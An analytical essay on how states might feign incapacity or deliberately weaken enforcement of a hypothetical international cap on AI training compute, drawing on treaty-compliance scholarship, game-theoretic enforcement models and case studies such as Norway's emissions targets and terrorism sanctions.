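# Feigned incapacity and deliberately weak enforcement in international AI agreements

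## What it means for a state to be unable, unwilling or not obliged to enforce

Many international agreements oblige a government to control the actions of companies on its territory, their customers, and the shippers who carry their goods. A government can break such an agreement by letting a company do what the agreement forbids, then telling the other parties that it lacked the means to prevent it. Sometimes that claim is true. When it is false, the government is feigning incapacity, and outsiders struggle to disprove the claim because the government holds most of the evidence.

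Suppose that a treaty caps the computation anyone may use for a single training run, the weeks or months of processing that turn data into an AI model. A company uses several times the limit in a data centre outside the capital. When the other parties complain, the government replies that it regrets what happened but could not have stopped it. No such treaty exists, but researchers have studied how one might work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a cap of this sort as one of three example goals, partly because the size of a run is a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model.

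The excuse of incapacity depends on a company, rather than the government, having done what the agreement forbids. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) illustrates the difference with older treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, and even the poorest state can refrain. Under treaties on sulphur dioxide, by contrast, governments promise to cut emissions that power stations and drivers produce, so each government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and build an administration that can enforce them. A cap on training runs resembles the sulphur treaties as long as private companies do the training. If governments took over the largest AI projects, a future that Scher and Thiergart assume for their study, the excuse would mostly disappear, because a government could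 hardly claim to be unable to stop its own project.

### What a government can answer

Besides claiming that it could not act, the government in the example could say that it did not know. That might well be true, because Scher and Thiergart expect that under a ban, violators would spread a large run across many small data centres to hide it. But finding out requires paying for inspectors and meters, and a government that never paid for any will often be telling the truth when it says it did not know.

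Or the government could deny that it has a duty to enforce. It may never have joined the treaty, or the treaty may cover only domestic companies and this one is foreign. Singapore, a hub of the chip trade, says it has no obligation to enforce American export controls.

The state could also argue that the run was lawful. If the drafters did not specify whether the cap counts the computation a company spends on refining a model after the main run, either reading is reasonable. Governments have used such gaps before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required certain radars to stand on the edge of the national territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border. The United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the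 lack of an American response had encouraged it. Their other example involves private companies. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, prohibits import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for private Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and the United States never imposed an official quota.

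States rarely refuse outright to comply. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* counts very few open violations of disarmament treaties since 1945. Even North Korea, while turning away nuclear inspectors, offered a series of excuses and claimed to be in full compliance.

Lawyers can often read the treaty to test a state's claim that it had no duty or that it acted lawfully. To test a claim of inability or ignorance, they need to know whom the government employs, what it can measure, what powers its officials hold and what those officials knew at the time.

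### Four conditions behind one excuse

State capacity is a government's practical ability to make people and firms on its territory obey a rule. It consists of staff, money, skills, legal powers and control. A government said to have had too little capacity may have been in any of four different conditions.

Genuine incapacity means that a government wants to enforce a rule but lacks the means. In the example, parliament has written the cap into law and the regulator has advertised for engineers who can read a data centre's logs, but the country has only a handful of them and the company employs them all.

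A government in a state of avoidable incapacity also lacks the means to enforce, but it could acquire them without an excessive burden and chooses not to. Suppose the regulator's office is again empty, but the treaty's secretariat had offered to train and pay six inspectors, and the ministry let the offer lapse. If the government then says "We could not have stopped it", that is true of the day of the run, but it is misleading because the government could have acquired the means during the three years before.

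A government feigns incapacity when it has the means to enforce an agreement but denies having them. For example, it might conceal from the other parties that the electricity utility reports a site's load every hour, that the security service has people who know what that load implies, and that a minister could have cut the power under existing law.

Deliberate laxity means that a government enforces less than it could because it gains from the violations, whatever it says about its ability. The term is defined by motive, so it overlaps with others. A government that feigns incapacity is usually covering for laxity, but a lax government may make no claim about its means and say instead that it has other priorities. A government that leaves its inspectorate unstaffed because it wants a company's model is both deliberately lax and avoidably incapable. If the reason is thrift or neglect, it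 is only avoidably incapable.

Whether a state is unable, unwilling or not obliged to enforce, observers abroad may see the same things: a training run above the cap, no penalty and a statement of regret. The size of the regulator's budget does not show which explanation is correct, because the regulator may lack the means for good or bad reasons, or another part of the state may have them. A strong government's failure to enforce does not prove bad faith either. When international inspectors examined Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the Gulf War, they learned that it had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where, as Chayes and Chayes point out, the will and ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest.

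*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) described the same difficulty for scholars who try to measure compliance. Governments often behave in ways that are "intentionally ambiguous, dilatory, or confusing", while others make honest efforts that fall short. This gives a willing violator plausible deniability, because the available evidence will not refute its claim that it had no part in the violation.

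### Obligations of conduct and of result

How far incapacity excuses a government in law depends on what the government promised. It may have promised that something will or will not happen, which is an obligation of result, or promised to make an effort, which is an obligation of conduct.

The training cap could be drafted in two ways. In the first, each party guarantees that no run above the limit will take place on its territory. Complaining states then need to prove only that such a run happened there. A lack of inspectors is no defence, though there are narrow defences for events that no government could have resisted. In the second, each party promises to take all reasonable measures to prevent such runs. The run alone is then not enough to prove a breach. Complaining states must also show what the government could have done but didn't, and a government that did what it could has a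 full defence.

General international law often imposes a duty of effort. In an advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (2025) repeated its earlier holding that a duty to prevent harm requires states to "employ all means reasonably available to them" but does not require them to succeed whatever the circumstances. The measures required vary with each state's capabilities, which is fair to poor states but also gives states a reason to look poorer than they are. The Court added that due diligence requires some vigilance in enforcing rules as well as passing them. Using a firm verb in the text of an agreement may not change much. The Court cited a general obligation to "ensure" that activities under a state's control respect the environment, but still treated the duty of prevention as one of effort.

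If a treaty made every duty one of result, a weak state that signed would be in breach the first time a company outwitted it, so it would have good reason to stay out. Drafters could instead demand results only for steps the government itself controls. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* gives an example from the climate treaties, the obligation to adopt national policies. In an AI treaty, the equivalents might be passing the cap into law, keeping a register of chips and admitting inspectors.

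Some governments may be unable to carry out even modest treaty duties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its parties to report their consumption of these chemicals every year. Chayes and Chayes note that only about half had fully done so four years after the signing. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries, which for the most part could not comply without technical help.

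### How much noncompliance is deliberate?

Chayes and Chayes come close to saying that nearly all failures to enforce are honest, which would make feigned incapacity rare. They hold that governments seldom set out to violate a treaty. Officials follow established rules because reconsidering every decision takes effort, states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and governments feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous language, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. They treat these as a lawyer would, as defences to a charge of breach, so there is no violation if the other parties accept the defence. On this account, the remedies are help, openness and negotiation, with little place for punishment.

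They add the condition that the state must be acting in good faith. They also acknowledge that nobody can measure the general rate of compliance, and they present the inclination to comply as a useful working assumption. Their claim that wilful violations are infrequent therefore rests largely on experience and judgment. They do cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

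Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but disputed what follows from it. They argued that states mostly choose treaties they would have little reason to break. In their analogy, a school board member finds that orchestras play no more wrong notes than before, even though rehearsals have been cut, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras switched to easier music.

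What matters for Downs and colleagues is the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They worked through a model of two countries that would each set a tariff of 100 percent if left alone. A treaty lowers both tariffs. Either side can gain for one period by cheating, after which the other side suspends the agreement for a number of periods. Write T for what a country gets in the period when it cheats, C for what it gets in a period when both comply, and P for a period of suspension. Let δ be the weight a country gives to the next period compared with the present one. The treaty holds for a suspension of n periods if

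T − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × (C − P).

The left side is the temptation, and the right side is the punishment. As the treaty deepens, the temptation grows faster than the benefit of complying. With δ at 0.95, two periods of suspension can support a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures come from assumed payoffs and show only the direction of the effect.

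The historical evidence supports the same conclusion, though it is patchier. The SALT II arms treaty let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers signed after the First World War, was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Japan built cruisers well above their announced size, and a lack of capacity could not explain that. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep arms agreements of the late Cold War held without provisions for enforcement, but they doubt how much this proves, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing.

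Their fisheries example comes closest to avoidable incapacity. Compliance with the catch rules of eleven international commissions was poor for decades. Monitoring catches is expensive, so limited capacity played a part. But the main violators included rich countries that could have paid for monitoring, and their governments saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that foreign crews were likely to ignore.

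For a cap on AI training, the argument about depth is more persuasive. The cap would bind hardest on the governments and companies that most want to exceed it, and good compliance with undemanding treaties is poor evidence of how they would behave. This does not refute the Chayes account of capacity. The Iraqi purchases and the missing ozone reports were real failures, and a rule that treated every such failure as cheating would punish many honest governments. The tariff model also has a gap, because it assumes that the injured country can recognise a violation and respond to it, while a plausible excuse leaves that country unsure whether there is anything to punish.

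Putnam (1988) had already named both kinds of failure. Voluntary defection is a deliberate breach by a government that expects to gain from it. Involuntary defection occurs when the leader who made a promise cannot keep it because others at home refuse to go along. Putnam's examples include the American government's promise, in trade talks of the 1960s, to abolish a method of valuing imports, which Congress declined to approve. He calls this failed ratification, and he counts as ratification any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement. Labour unions that withhold their cooperation from an austerity programme can therefore cause it, just as a parliament can. By extension, so can an agency that refuses to enforce a cap. Genuine incapacity includes these cases as well as that of an agency with no staff.

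Putnam also saw that voluntary and involuntary defection are hard to tell apart, and that a negotiator "might seek to misrepresent a voluntary defection as involuntary". He supposed that concern for reputation would limit this practice, but left open how strongly.

### AI agreements as of December 2026

No agreement in force obliges states to limit AI development. The declarations governments have signed at AI summits since 2023 are political statements. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding AI treaty. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no ceiling on training runs or computing power. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's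 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page recorded a single ratification, by the European Union in May, and no entry into force. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention also leaves each party some choice in how it deals with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

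No government has yet had a training cap to break, so evidence about how one might do so has to come from elsewhere. The nearest source is US export controls, which forbid the sale of certain advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations without a licence. A treaty would have to track the same chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors would do better to follow the chips than to search for secret data centres, and that this works only if governments can keep chips from being smuggled out of the monitored supply chain. The actors are similar too: private sellers and buyers, intermediaries in several countries, and governments that may or may not look closely. National export controls have also served international agreements before. The suppliers who helped Iraq got past national rules that implemented an understanding among nuclear exporters in support of the Non-Proliferation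 Treaty.

But the chip controls are American rules that other governments never agreed to. A host state, the country that houses the chips or the data centre, can answer an American complaint by saying that it has no duty to act. A party to a treaty could not say that about its own promise. A host state may also police a foreign rule less carefully than one it had negotiated and signed. The record of chip smuggling is therefore better evidence of what governments can detect, and of the routes companies use, than of whether those governments would keep an agreement they had signed.

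## When a government gains by not enforcing

To keep a promise to control its companies, a government has to pay inspectors, take cases to court and anger people who make money from what it now forbids. If it lets the violations happen, it faces harm at home and a poorer reputation abroad. *Weak sovereignty and interstate war* (Wolford and Rider, 2024) models how a government chooses between enforcing its promise and tolerating violations. The model covers states that bargain under the threat of war, but governments face the same choice under any agreement that private parties can break.

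### The cost of making a group obey

In the model, a foreign state and a domestic government divide something worth 1 in total, such as territory, trade or control over a policy. The foreign state proposes to keep a share x, so a higher x means harsher terms for the domestic side. A domestic group, perhaps an army, a militia or some firms, takes no part in the talks but can break any agreement the two governments reach. For a cap on AI training, x would be the cap's strictness, and the group would be the companies that want to exceed it.

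The group gains v times x from a violation, so harsh terms tempt it more than mild ones. It also pays an upfront cost c, for example to conceal a smuggling route. To deter it, the government has to threaten a penalty of at least vx − c, which is the group's net gain. Each unit of penalty costs the government k. This figure is high when money is short or the police are busy elsewhere. If the group goes ahead, the two states together suffer harm D, and the domestic government bears a share d of it. The government enforces only if

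k(vx − c) ≤ dD.

Wolford and Rider plot an example with v = 0.4, c = 0.1, k = 1, d = 0.4 and D = 0.25. Terms up to x = 0.25 need no enforcement, because the group's gain does not cover its upfront cost. At x = 0.4, the government needs a penalty of 0.06, which costs it 0.06. It enforces, because a violation would cost it more, 0.1. At x = 0.6, enforcement would cost 0.14, more than the violation would, so the government does not enforce. It stops enforcing once x exceeds 0.5.

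If most of the harm falls abroad and the government's share is only 0.1, a violation harms it by 0.025, and it stops enforcing at about x = 0.31. Quadrupling the cost of enforcement while keeping the share at 0.4 gives exactly the same stopping point. An outsider who saw only where enforcement stopped could not tell whether the government found enforcement expensive or bore little of the harm.

Much of the harm from a forbidden training run, whether from an accident, misuse or a rival's military advantage, could fall on other countries, and the host state might bear only a small part of it. With American chip controls, the host state's share may be close to zero, because Washington is mainly worried about losses to the United States.

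### Subsidies, tolerated violations and war

The foreign state in the model can foresee all this when it makes its proposal, and its offer depends on how well the domestic government would do in a war. The problem doesn't arise for a government with good prospects, because it can insist on terms so mild that its subjects obey without policing.

Weaker governments accept terms that tempt their subjects to disobey, and the foreign state may then find it worthwhile to compensate the government for enforcement by asking for less. In one of Wolford and Rider's examples, the domestic government could get 0.6 by fighting, so the foreign state could take 0.4 if the government's subjects always obeyed. But the government will lose about 0.04 by enforcing the terms, so the foreign state takes only about 0.36 to make up for that loss.

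Sometimes the foreign state does better by tolerating violations. In another example, it takes 0.64 and loses 0.09 when the group breaks the agreement, which leaves it 0.55. The harshest terms the government would enforce would give it 0.53, and war would give it 0.5. War becomes the foreign state's best choice if violations would do more damage than the fighting and a proposal generous enough to secure enforcement would leave it with less than it could win by fighting.

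Subsidies work poorly on a government that bears little of the harm. In one case, the foreign state could get 0.45 by fighting and the domestic government could get 0.3, with the other numbers as in the first example. If the government bears 0.4 of the harm, it will enforce terms of up to 0.5, and the foreign state settles for that. If the government bears only 0.1, it will enforce terms of at most 0.31, and the foreign state would rather fight or tolerate violations.

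Wolford and Rider's example of war is the American expedition into Mexico. In March 1916 the rebel leader Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico. President Venustiano Carranza was fighting rebels in the north and the south with an army that often disobeyed him, and he could not credibly promise to contain Villa. American troops crossed the border five days later and scattered Villa's forces. In January 1917 President Wilson decided to withdraw the American troops, once the raids had stopped and Carranza's troops had shown they could take on Villa's men near the border.

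Their example of subsidised enforcement is the Soviet withdrawal from East Germany. Soviet leaders were likely to agree, reluctantly, to leave, but nobody knew whether their demoralised soldiers would obey. West Germany let the soldiers exchange their East German savings for West German marks at two to one. It also committed just over a billion marks towards housing the troops in late 1990 and 12 billion for new homes in the Soviet Union.

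The German case fits the model less well than the Mexican one. The model is about paying a government to punish disobedience, and it sets aside direct payments to the group that might disobey. In the German case, much of the money went to the soldiers or their housing, which gave them less reason to disobey. Wolford and Rider argue that the concessions left Moscow with resources to enforce the deal if necessary, but acknowledge that this is hard to observe, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

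The model also assumes that everyone knows what enforcement costs and can see how much of it the government does. The Americans could see that Carranza was weak. A government in this model cannot pretend to be weak, so explaining why a violator would imitate a weak state requires a different model.

### When the government profits from the violation

In Wolford and Rider's model, a violation always costs the government something. Some of their own examples fit that assumption poorly. In the 11th century, officials of China's Song dynasty encouraged traders to smuggle goods across the border with the neighbouring Liao empire, and local officials shared the profits. In 1914, elements of the Serbian government gave material support to the plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Wolford and Rider represent the Serbian case with a low d, the government's share of the harm, since Austria-Hungary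 bore most of it. But a small share of the harm would explain only why a government chose not to stop a violation, not why its officials helped.

A simple extension, which is not in Wolford and Rider's article, adds a benefit B that the government draws from the violation. It might be tax revenue, jobs or votes. Under an AI treaty it could be the use of a model that a company had trained in breach of the cap. The government now enforces only if

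k(vx − c) ≤ dD − B.

In the first example, the government's share of the harm, dD, is 0.1. If it also gains 0.04 from a violation, its net loss is 0.06, and it stops enforcing at x = 0.4 instead of 0.5. Suppose the agreed terms are 0.45, so that enforcement costs 0.08. The government won't enforce them, because the cost is more than its net loss. If another country sent inspectors and halved the cost to 0.04, the government would enforce them.

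If the gain is 0.12, the right-hand side is negative. The cost of enforcement cannot fall below zero, so the government will not enforce even if help reduces that cost to nothing.

A government is "unable" to enforce if it would do so at some lower cost but not at the cost it faces, and "unwilling" if its gain from the violation exceeds its own share of the harm. A government with a gain of 0.04 is reluctant and may exaggerate its difficulties, but money and training can still change what it does. If the gain is 0.12, the other parties would instead have to make the violation more damaging to the government or less profitable.

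The cost k depends partly on the government's own choices. A government that is unwilling to enforce gains nothing from lowering k, and it has a reason to leave the inspectorate unstaffed, because it can then truthfully claim incapacity. A government feigns incapacity when it reports a higher k than it faces.

In practice, people within a government may have different interests. A finance ministry may want the tax revenue, a regulator may want to do its job, and an official may have taken a bribe. The inequality is still useful because it separates the cost of enforcement from whether the people in charge want to enforce.

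### More capacity, less compliance

If failures to enforce came mainly from weakness, stronger states should comply more, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Downs and his colleagues would expect capacity to make little difference, since they argue that states keep undemanding promises and break demanding ones. A statistical study of 31 European states over three decades, published in 2020, concluded instead that higher capacity went with less compliance.

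The agreements were five protocols to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. They set national limits on sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and organic vapours such as those from solvents. A country either met its limit by the deadline or missed it by a known percentage, so nobody had to judge what counted as compliance. Germany's 2010 emissions of nitrogen oxides were 23 percent above its limit. The study compared 176 such targets with two measures of capacity: income per person, and a World Bank index of government effectiveness that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. After allowing for how ambitious each target was, one more point on the index, roughly the gap between Portugal and Finland, was associated with a result worse by about 11 percent of the target. More effective governments did worse in all twelve main versions of the analysis, though in one of them the relationship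 was too weak to rule out chance.

Norway suggests how this could happen. It missed its 2010 target for nitrogen oxides although experts had warned the government early and repeatedly. A 1999 study put the cost of compliance at a modest 200 to 300 million kroner a year. Officials proposed several times to tax the emissions, but ministers did little until 2007. Meanwhile, other ministries used the state's considerable skill to expand oil and gas production, a large source of the same emissions. In 2003 the government sped up the licensing of new production and widened a tax incentive for exploration. Harald Rensvik, then the top civil servant in the environment ministry, recalled that attempts to cut emissions kept conflicting with economic interests that had backing at the highest political level.

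In the extended model, a capable state has a lower k, but its skill may also raise B. Norway's officials were good at working out how to cut emissions and at finding oil, and politicians cared more about the oil. Similarly, a country with excellent engineers and a competent civil service could find it easier to monitor data centres but also get more out of a forbidden AI model.

The study does not establish that intention was the reason. It did not measure how much each government wanted to comply, and its explanation was developed after the statistical result, using evidence from one country and largely from one well-placed official. Rich countries may also have struggled to meet their targets because they burned more fuel. States chose whether to join and negotiated their own limits, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Most of the countries had middling or high capacity by world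 standards, so the result provides little evidence about truly weak states. Earlier research on compliance with environmental agreements and European Union law had found that capacity either improved compliance or had no effect. The safest reading is that capacity does not guarantee compliance, even in a country as well run as Norway.

### How a government produces weak enforcement

A company deciding whether to exceed a training cap will consider the expected penalty, which is the chance that somebody detects the run, times the chance that the case then ends in a fine, times the size of the fine. In Wolford and Rider's example, terms of 0.4 require an expected penalty of 0.06. A fine of 0.24 is enough if inspectors catch half of all violations and half of those cases end in a fine. If any one of these three figures is halved, the group breaks the agreement. A government that wants the violation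 can therefore weaken whichever part is easiest to explain.

A government can weaken enforcement through the law itself. Parliament might apply the cap only to companies registered in the country, and leave out foreign firms that rent its data centres. Officials can then say truthfully that nobody broke the law. In *Enforcement Process Tracing*, Bozçağa and Holland (2018) studied squatting in Colombian cities and building permits in Turkish ones. They call it dilution when politicians undercut what a regulation was meant to do instead of declining to enforce it. Legislators can also keep changing a legal limit. Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021), in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, connect the frequent changes in Italy's limit on cash payments to electoral politics.

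Governments can also weaken enforcement by keeping its budget small, and rich governments do this too. Dewey and colleagues describe how politicians in Bavaria, competing with other German states over taxes, reduced the number of inspections of small and medium-sized businesses. Dewey and Di Carlo (2022), in *Governing through non‐enforcement*, treat such selective leniency as an industrial policy, a way for governments in advanced democracies to shape markets. A government can even avoid making any single institution responsible for enforcement. In Lima, Peru, no single institution was responsible for monitoring illegal occupations of land, so Holland, in *Forbearance*, had to piece together an estimate from the defence ministry, the agency for state property and the district governments.

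It is easier still for a government to remain unaware of violations. If the law does not require data centres to report large training runs, or chip dealers to identify their customers, the regulator may never learn of a violation.

A government can also say that it will investigate once another state sends a formal request with evidence. This sounds cooperative, and there are decent reasons for it, such as protecting companies from rumours spread by foreign competitors. But most of the evidence is on that government's own territory. The complaining state may know that a shipment of chips arrived but be unable to find out which building it went to. By the time it has gathered enough evidence to satisfy the government, the training run may be over.

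Delay can have the same effect after a case has begun. Courts in Bogotá have six months by law to decide whether to order an illegal settlement demolished, but officials told Holland that the average was closer to a year. Cases in Lima took between five and ten years. By then families had built homes and judges found it impractical to remove them, so most cases ended with a negotiated transfer of the land to the squatters. A trained model would be even harder to undo, because a company can copy it well before a court can schedule a hearing.

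Penalties may be too low to deter violations. If exceeding the cap is worth 0.06 to a company after its costs, a fine of 0.05 will not stop it, even if the company is certain to be fined. The government can inspect every site, publish every conviction and collect every fine while the violations continue.

A government can also punish some violators and spare others. Dewey and colleagues point out that enforcement agencies build a reputation by being strict in the most visible cases. Under a training cap, a regulator could prosecute a few small firms and leave alone the laboratory whose model the government wants, and it would still look active in the statistics. Comparing who gets punished can expose this pattern, though not always the reason for it. Dewey and colleagues cite research that found American antitrust authorities penalised foreign companies more than European authorities did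 under largely comparable rules.

All these practices also have innocent explanations. Courts are slow in many countries, and a short-staffed regulator has to choose its cases. Dewey and colleagues note that enforcement is less visible than lawmaking, so a government can pass a strict law and then weaken it with little public notice. Governments can also have motives other than bribes. In Cambodia and Vietnam, according to research they cite, payments from businesses that broke environmental laws helped to fund soldiers, civil servants, roads and schools. Security services may tolerate an offender who supplies information. Because the authorities can end their leniency at any time, a company that depends on it has good reason to do what they ask. That dependence could itself benefit a government that wants influence over an AI laboratory.

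### Telling a choice from a weakness

The most careful work on distinguishing unwillingness to enforce from inability concerns street vendors and squatters. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015) defines forbearance as leniency towards lawbreaking that a government intends and can revoke. Leniency counts as forbearance only if three conditions hold. First, the state must be able to punish the offence; otherwise the result is ordinary weak enforcement. Second, the politicians in charge must want something different from what the law prescribes; otherwise they will enforce it. Third, the state must be able to end the leniency later; if it has given up that right, it has in effect legalised the conduct. Holland's example is President Obama's decision in 2012 to suspend the deportation of young undocumented immigrants. The agents and the budget existed, the law was clear, and a later president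 could reverse the decision.

In the cities Holland studied, politicians gained votes by being lenient. Vendors in Lima valued the ability to sell on central streets at about $1,560 a year, while the city's largest welfare programme paid poor families around $115. A mayor who depended on poor voters therefore had a strong reason to leave the vendors alone.

Comparing enforcement with resources over time can help show whether weak enforcement is a choice. In Bogotá, operations against street vendors fell sharply after 2003, when the city's mayors began to draw their strongest support from poor voters. Holland's *Why all the illegal street vending* shows that the police budget rose in the same period, which does not fit a shortage of money. One of the mayors, Luis Garzón, said openly that he was "not going to tell the police to repress". Dewey and colleagues argue more generally that a real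 lack of capacity should change slowly, so sudden swings in enforcement suggest that somebody is deciding how much to enforce.

Another check is how the same officers treat other offences. Santiago, the capital of Chile, has one well-trained police force for the whole city. Holland asked officials in 34 districts how often they had called in the police against unlicensed vendors. Poor districts did so less often, after allowing for the number of vendors. Arrests for ordinary crime, however, followed the number of reported crimes and did not fall off in poor districts, so the police could evidently work there. Holland warns that the estimates are uncertain because there were so few districts, but the comparison is still useful. If a government really cannot trace AI chips, it should also have some trouble tracing other small, valuable, regulated goods.

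Where enforcement cases are recorded, researchers can see at which stage they stop. Holland used temporary water connections to estimate the number of new squatter settlements in Bogotá, about 23,000 between 2006 and 2011. She then counted the occupations inspectors had detected, the cases districts had opened, the demolition orders courts had approved, and the orders the mayor had signed and carried out. A lack of inspectors could explain why few cases get past detection, but it cannot explain why a mayor leaves court orders unsigned. In Lima, she found 212 evictions by legal means, compared with about 4,500 occupations in open court cases. Evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never went ahead.

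An accused government could exploit weaknesses in these tests. Holland calls the minimum level of capacity "delicate" to identify, because governments can avoid enforcing rules by withdrawing resources. The budget and enforcement then fall together, so a deliberate choice looks like a lack of money. States with the same resources may also have different numbers of rules to enforce. And a weak state can sometimes manage a crackdown without being able to enforce rules routinely, so a single successful raid on a chip smuggler would not prove that a government could stop the trade.

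Access to officials and files may be the larger obstacle. Holland spent thirteen months in the three cities and interviewed about 75 local politicians and 200 bureaucrats. Many of the politicians were candid because they could take pride in sparing the poor, and more than two-thirds of those she interviewed said they avoided enforcement because of its social costs. Foreign inspectors asking about a secret training run would not get such candid answers. The government would have told the officials who knew why a case had stalled to blame the budget, and it would also hold the files that could disprove that explanation.

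## Why a willing violator presents itself as a weak state

A government that wants an AI agreement violated can underfund its inspectorate and tell its officials to blame weak enforcement on the budget. Whether it gains from this depends on how other governments respond. The argument that it will gain has four premises.

A willing violator does best by looking like a weak state if four conditions hold. First, other governments must treat a state that chose not to enforce differently from one that could not. They do this when they threaten a government that let a violation happen on purpose but send money and trainers to one that lacked the means to stop it. Second, they must find it hard to tell from abroad which kind of state they are dealing with. Third, pretending must be a small burden compared with the punishment it avoids. It usually is, since leaving a post unfilled and issuing a statement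 of regret take little effort. Fourth, some governments must really be unable to enforce, because otherwise nobody would believe the excuse.

Any of the premises can fail. If the other parties punished every violation alike, or offered help in nearly every case, as Chayes and Chayes would, a violator would have less reason to pretend. Looking weak can also be dangerous for a government whose enemies would exploit it, and such a government may feign strength instead. *Economic coercion and the problem of sanctions-proofing* models governments that, when threatened with sanctions, act as if a foreign backer were lending them money so that the threat looks futile.

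### Sponsors and hosts of terrorism

Governments have faced this problem with terrorists who operate from foreign soil. Some states sponsor such groups with money, weapons or intelligence, while others host them because they cannot control their own territory. The usual advice is to impose sanctions on sponsors and to keep trading with hosts, so that they can afford to police the terrorists. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when the government under attack does not know whether it faces a sponsor or a host.

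The game has three players: the government, a foreign state and a terrorist group on that state's territory. Chance first determines whether the foreign state is a sponsor or a host, and the government knows only how likely each is. A sponsor decides whether the terrorists attack, while terrorists in a host state decide for themselves. The government sees any attack but not who ordered it, and then either imposes sanctions or continues trading. Finally, chance determines whether the terrorists get what they want.

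That outcome is worth 1 to whichever side prevails. A sponsor wants the terrorists to win, and a host wants the government to win. Supporting the terrorists lowers a sponsor's payoff by s, and fighting lowers the terrorists' payoff. Under sanctions, the foreign state loses the value of its economic ties with the government, and the government loses that value times the foreign state's capacity, because trade with a well-run country is worth more.

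The foreign state's capacity, m, runs from 1 to 2. Terrorists who get neither help nor hindrance succeed with probability p. A sponsor raises this to m × p, and a host lowers it to p/m. Sanctions leave a sponsor with less money for terrorists, so their chance falls to (m − 1) × p. They also leave a host with less money for police, so the terrorists' chance rises to p/(m − 1). In the main example, p is 0.3. If m is 1.4, the terrorists' chances of success are as follows.

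| | Trade continues | Government imposes sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign state is a sponsor | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| The foreign state is a host | 0.21 | 0.75 |

So the government wants to punish sponsors and spare hosts, and a sponsor wants to pass for a host.

### Where the pretence works

In the example, s is 0.35 and the economic ties are worth 0.18. Sponsorship is worthwhile only if m × p is greater than s, so the state needs a capacity above s/p, or 1.17. A state with a capacity of 1.1 could raise the terrorists' chance only to 0.33, which is less than s. If an attack comes from such a country, the government can conclude that the terrorists acted alone, and it keeps trading. Bapat and colleagues give the real example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo under Joseph Kabila. They think he probably wasn't sponsoring Hutu militias against Rwanda, since he did not control much of his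 own territory.

At the other end of the scale, the government can identify a sponsor but does not punish it. Sanctions on a known sponsor always reduce the terrorists' chance of success by 0.3, but the government loses 0.18 times m by imposing them, so they stop being worthwhile when m passes 0.3/0.18, or about 1.67. At a capacity of m = 1.8, a real host would hold independent terrorists to a chance of about 0.17, less than the 0.25 they lose by fighting, so they would not attack. An attack therefore shows that the host is a sponsor. The government still does nothing, because it would lose 0.32 by imposing sanctions and gain only 0.3.

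Bapat and colleagues apply this to Saudi Arabia in the 1990s. The United States suspected that Saudi charities were supporting al-Qaeda. The Saudi government denied any connection, though it had an extensive intelligence service and might have been expected to know. Washington imposed no sanctions. Sanctions could have raised petrol prices for Americans, or pushed up interest rates by leading the Saudis to buy less American government debt.

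At a capacity between 1.17 and 1.67, a state is strong enough to sponsor terrorists but not so strong that independent terrorists would never attack from its territory. Suppose its capacity is 1.4. If the government imposed sanctions after every attack, sponsors would give up, and the remaining attacks would come from host states, where sanctions do harm. If it never imposed sanctions, sponsors would attack freely, though independent terrorists would stay quiet because a host with its trade intact is too strong for them. The government therefore has to impose sanctions unpredictably, after some attacks but not others.

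The government imposes sanctions surprisingly rarely. By the model's formulas, it would have to be about 94 percent sure that a state with a capacity of 1.4 was a sponsor before sanctions were worth the risk. Sanctioning a sponsor raises the government's payoff by only 0.05, because lost trade offsets most of the benefit, while sanctioning a state that is not a sponsor lowers it by 0.79. If the government initially thinks the state is 45 percent likely to be a sponsor, it imposes sanctions after about 7 percent of attacks, even though sponsors are behind 94 percent of them. If it is initially 95 percent sure, it still imposes sanctions after only about 15 percent of attacks.

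A sponsor's denial can therefore protect it even when nearly everyone thinks the denial is false, as long as enough doubt remains to make punishment not worth the risk. If trade were worth 0.05 instead of 0.18, the government would need to be only about 72 percent sure before punishing the sponsor, so the same excuse protects a valuable trading partner better than a minor one.

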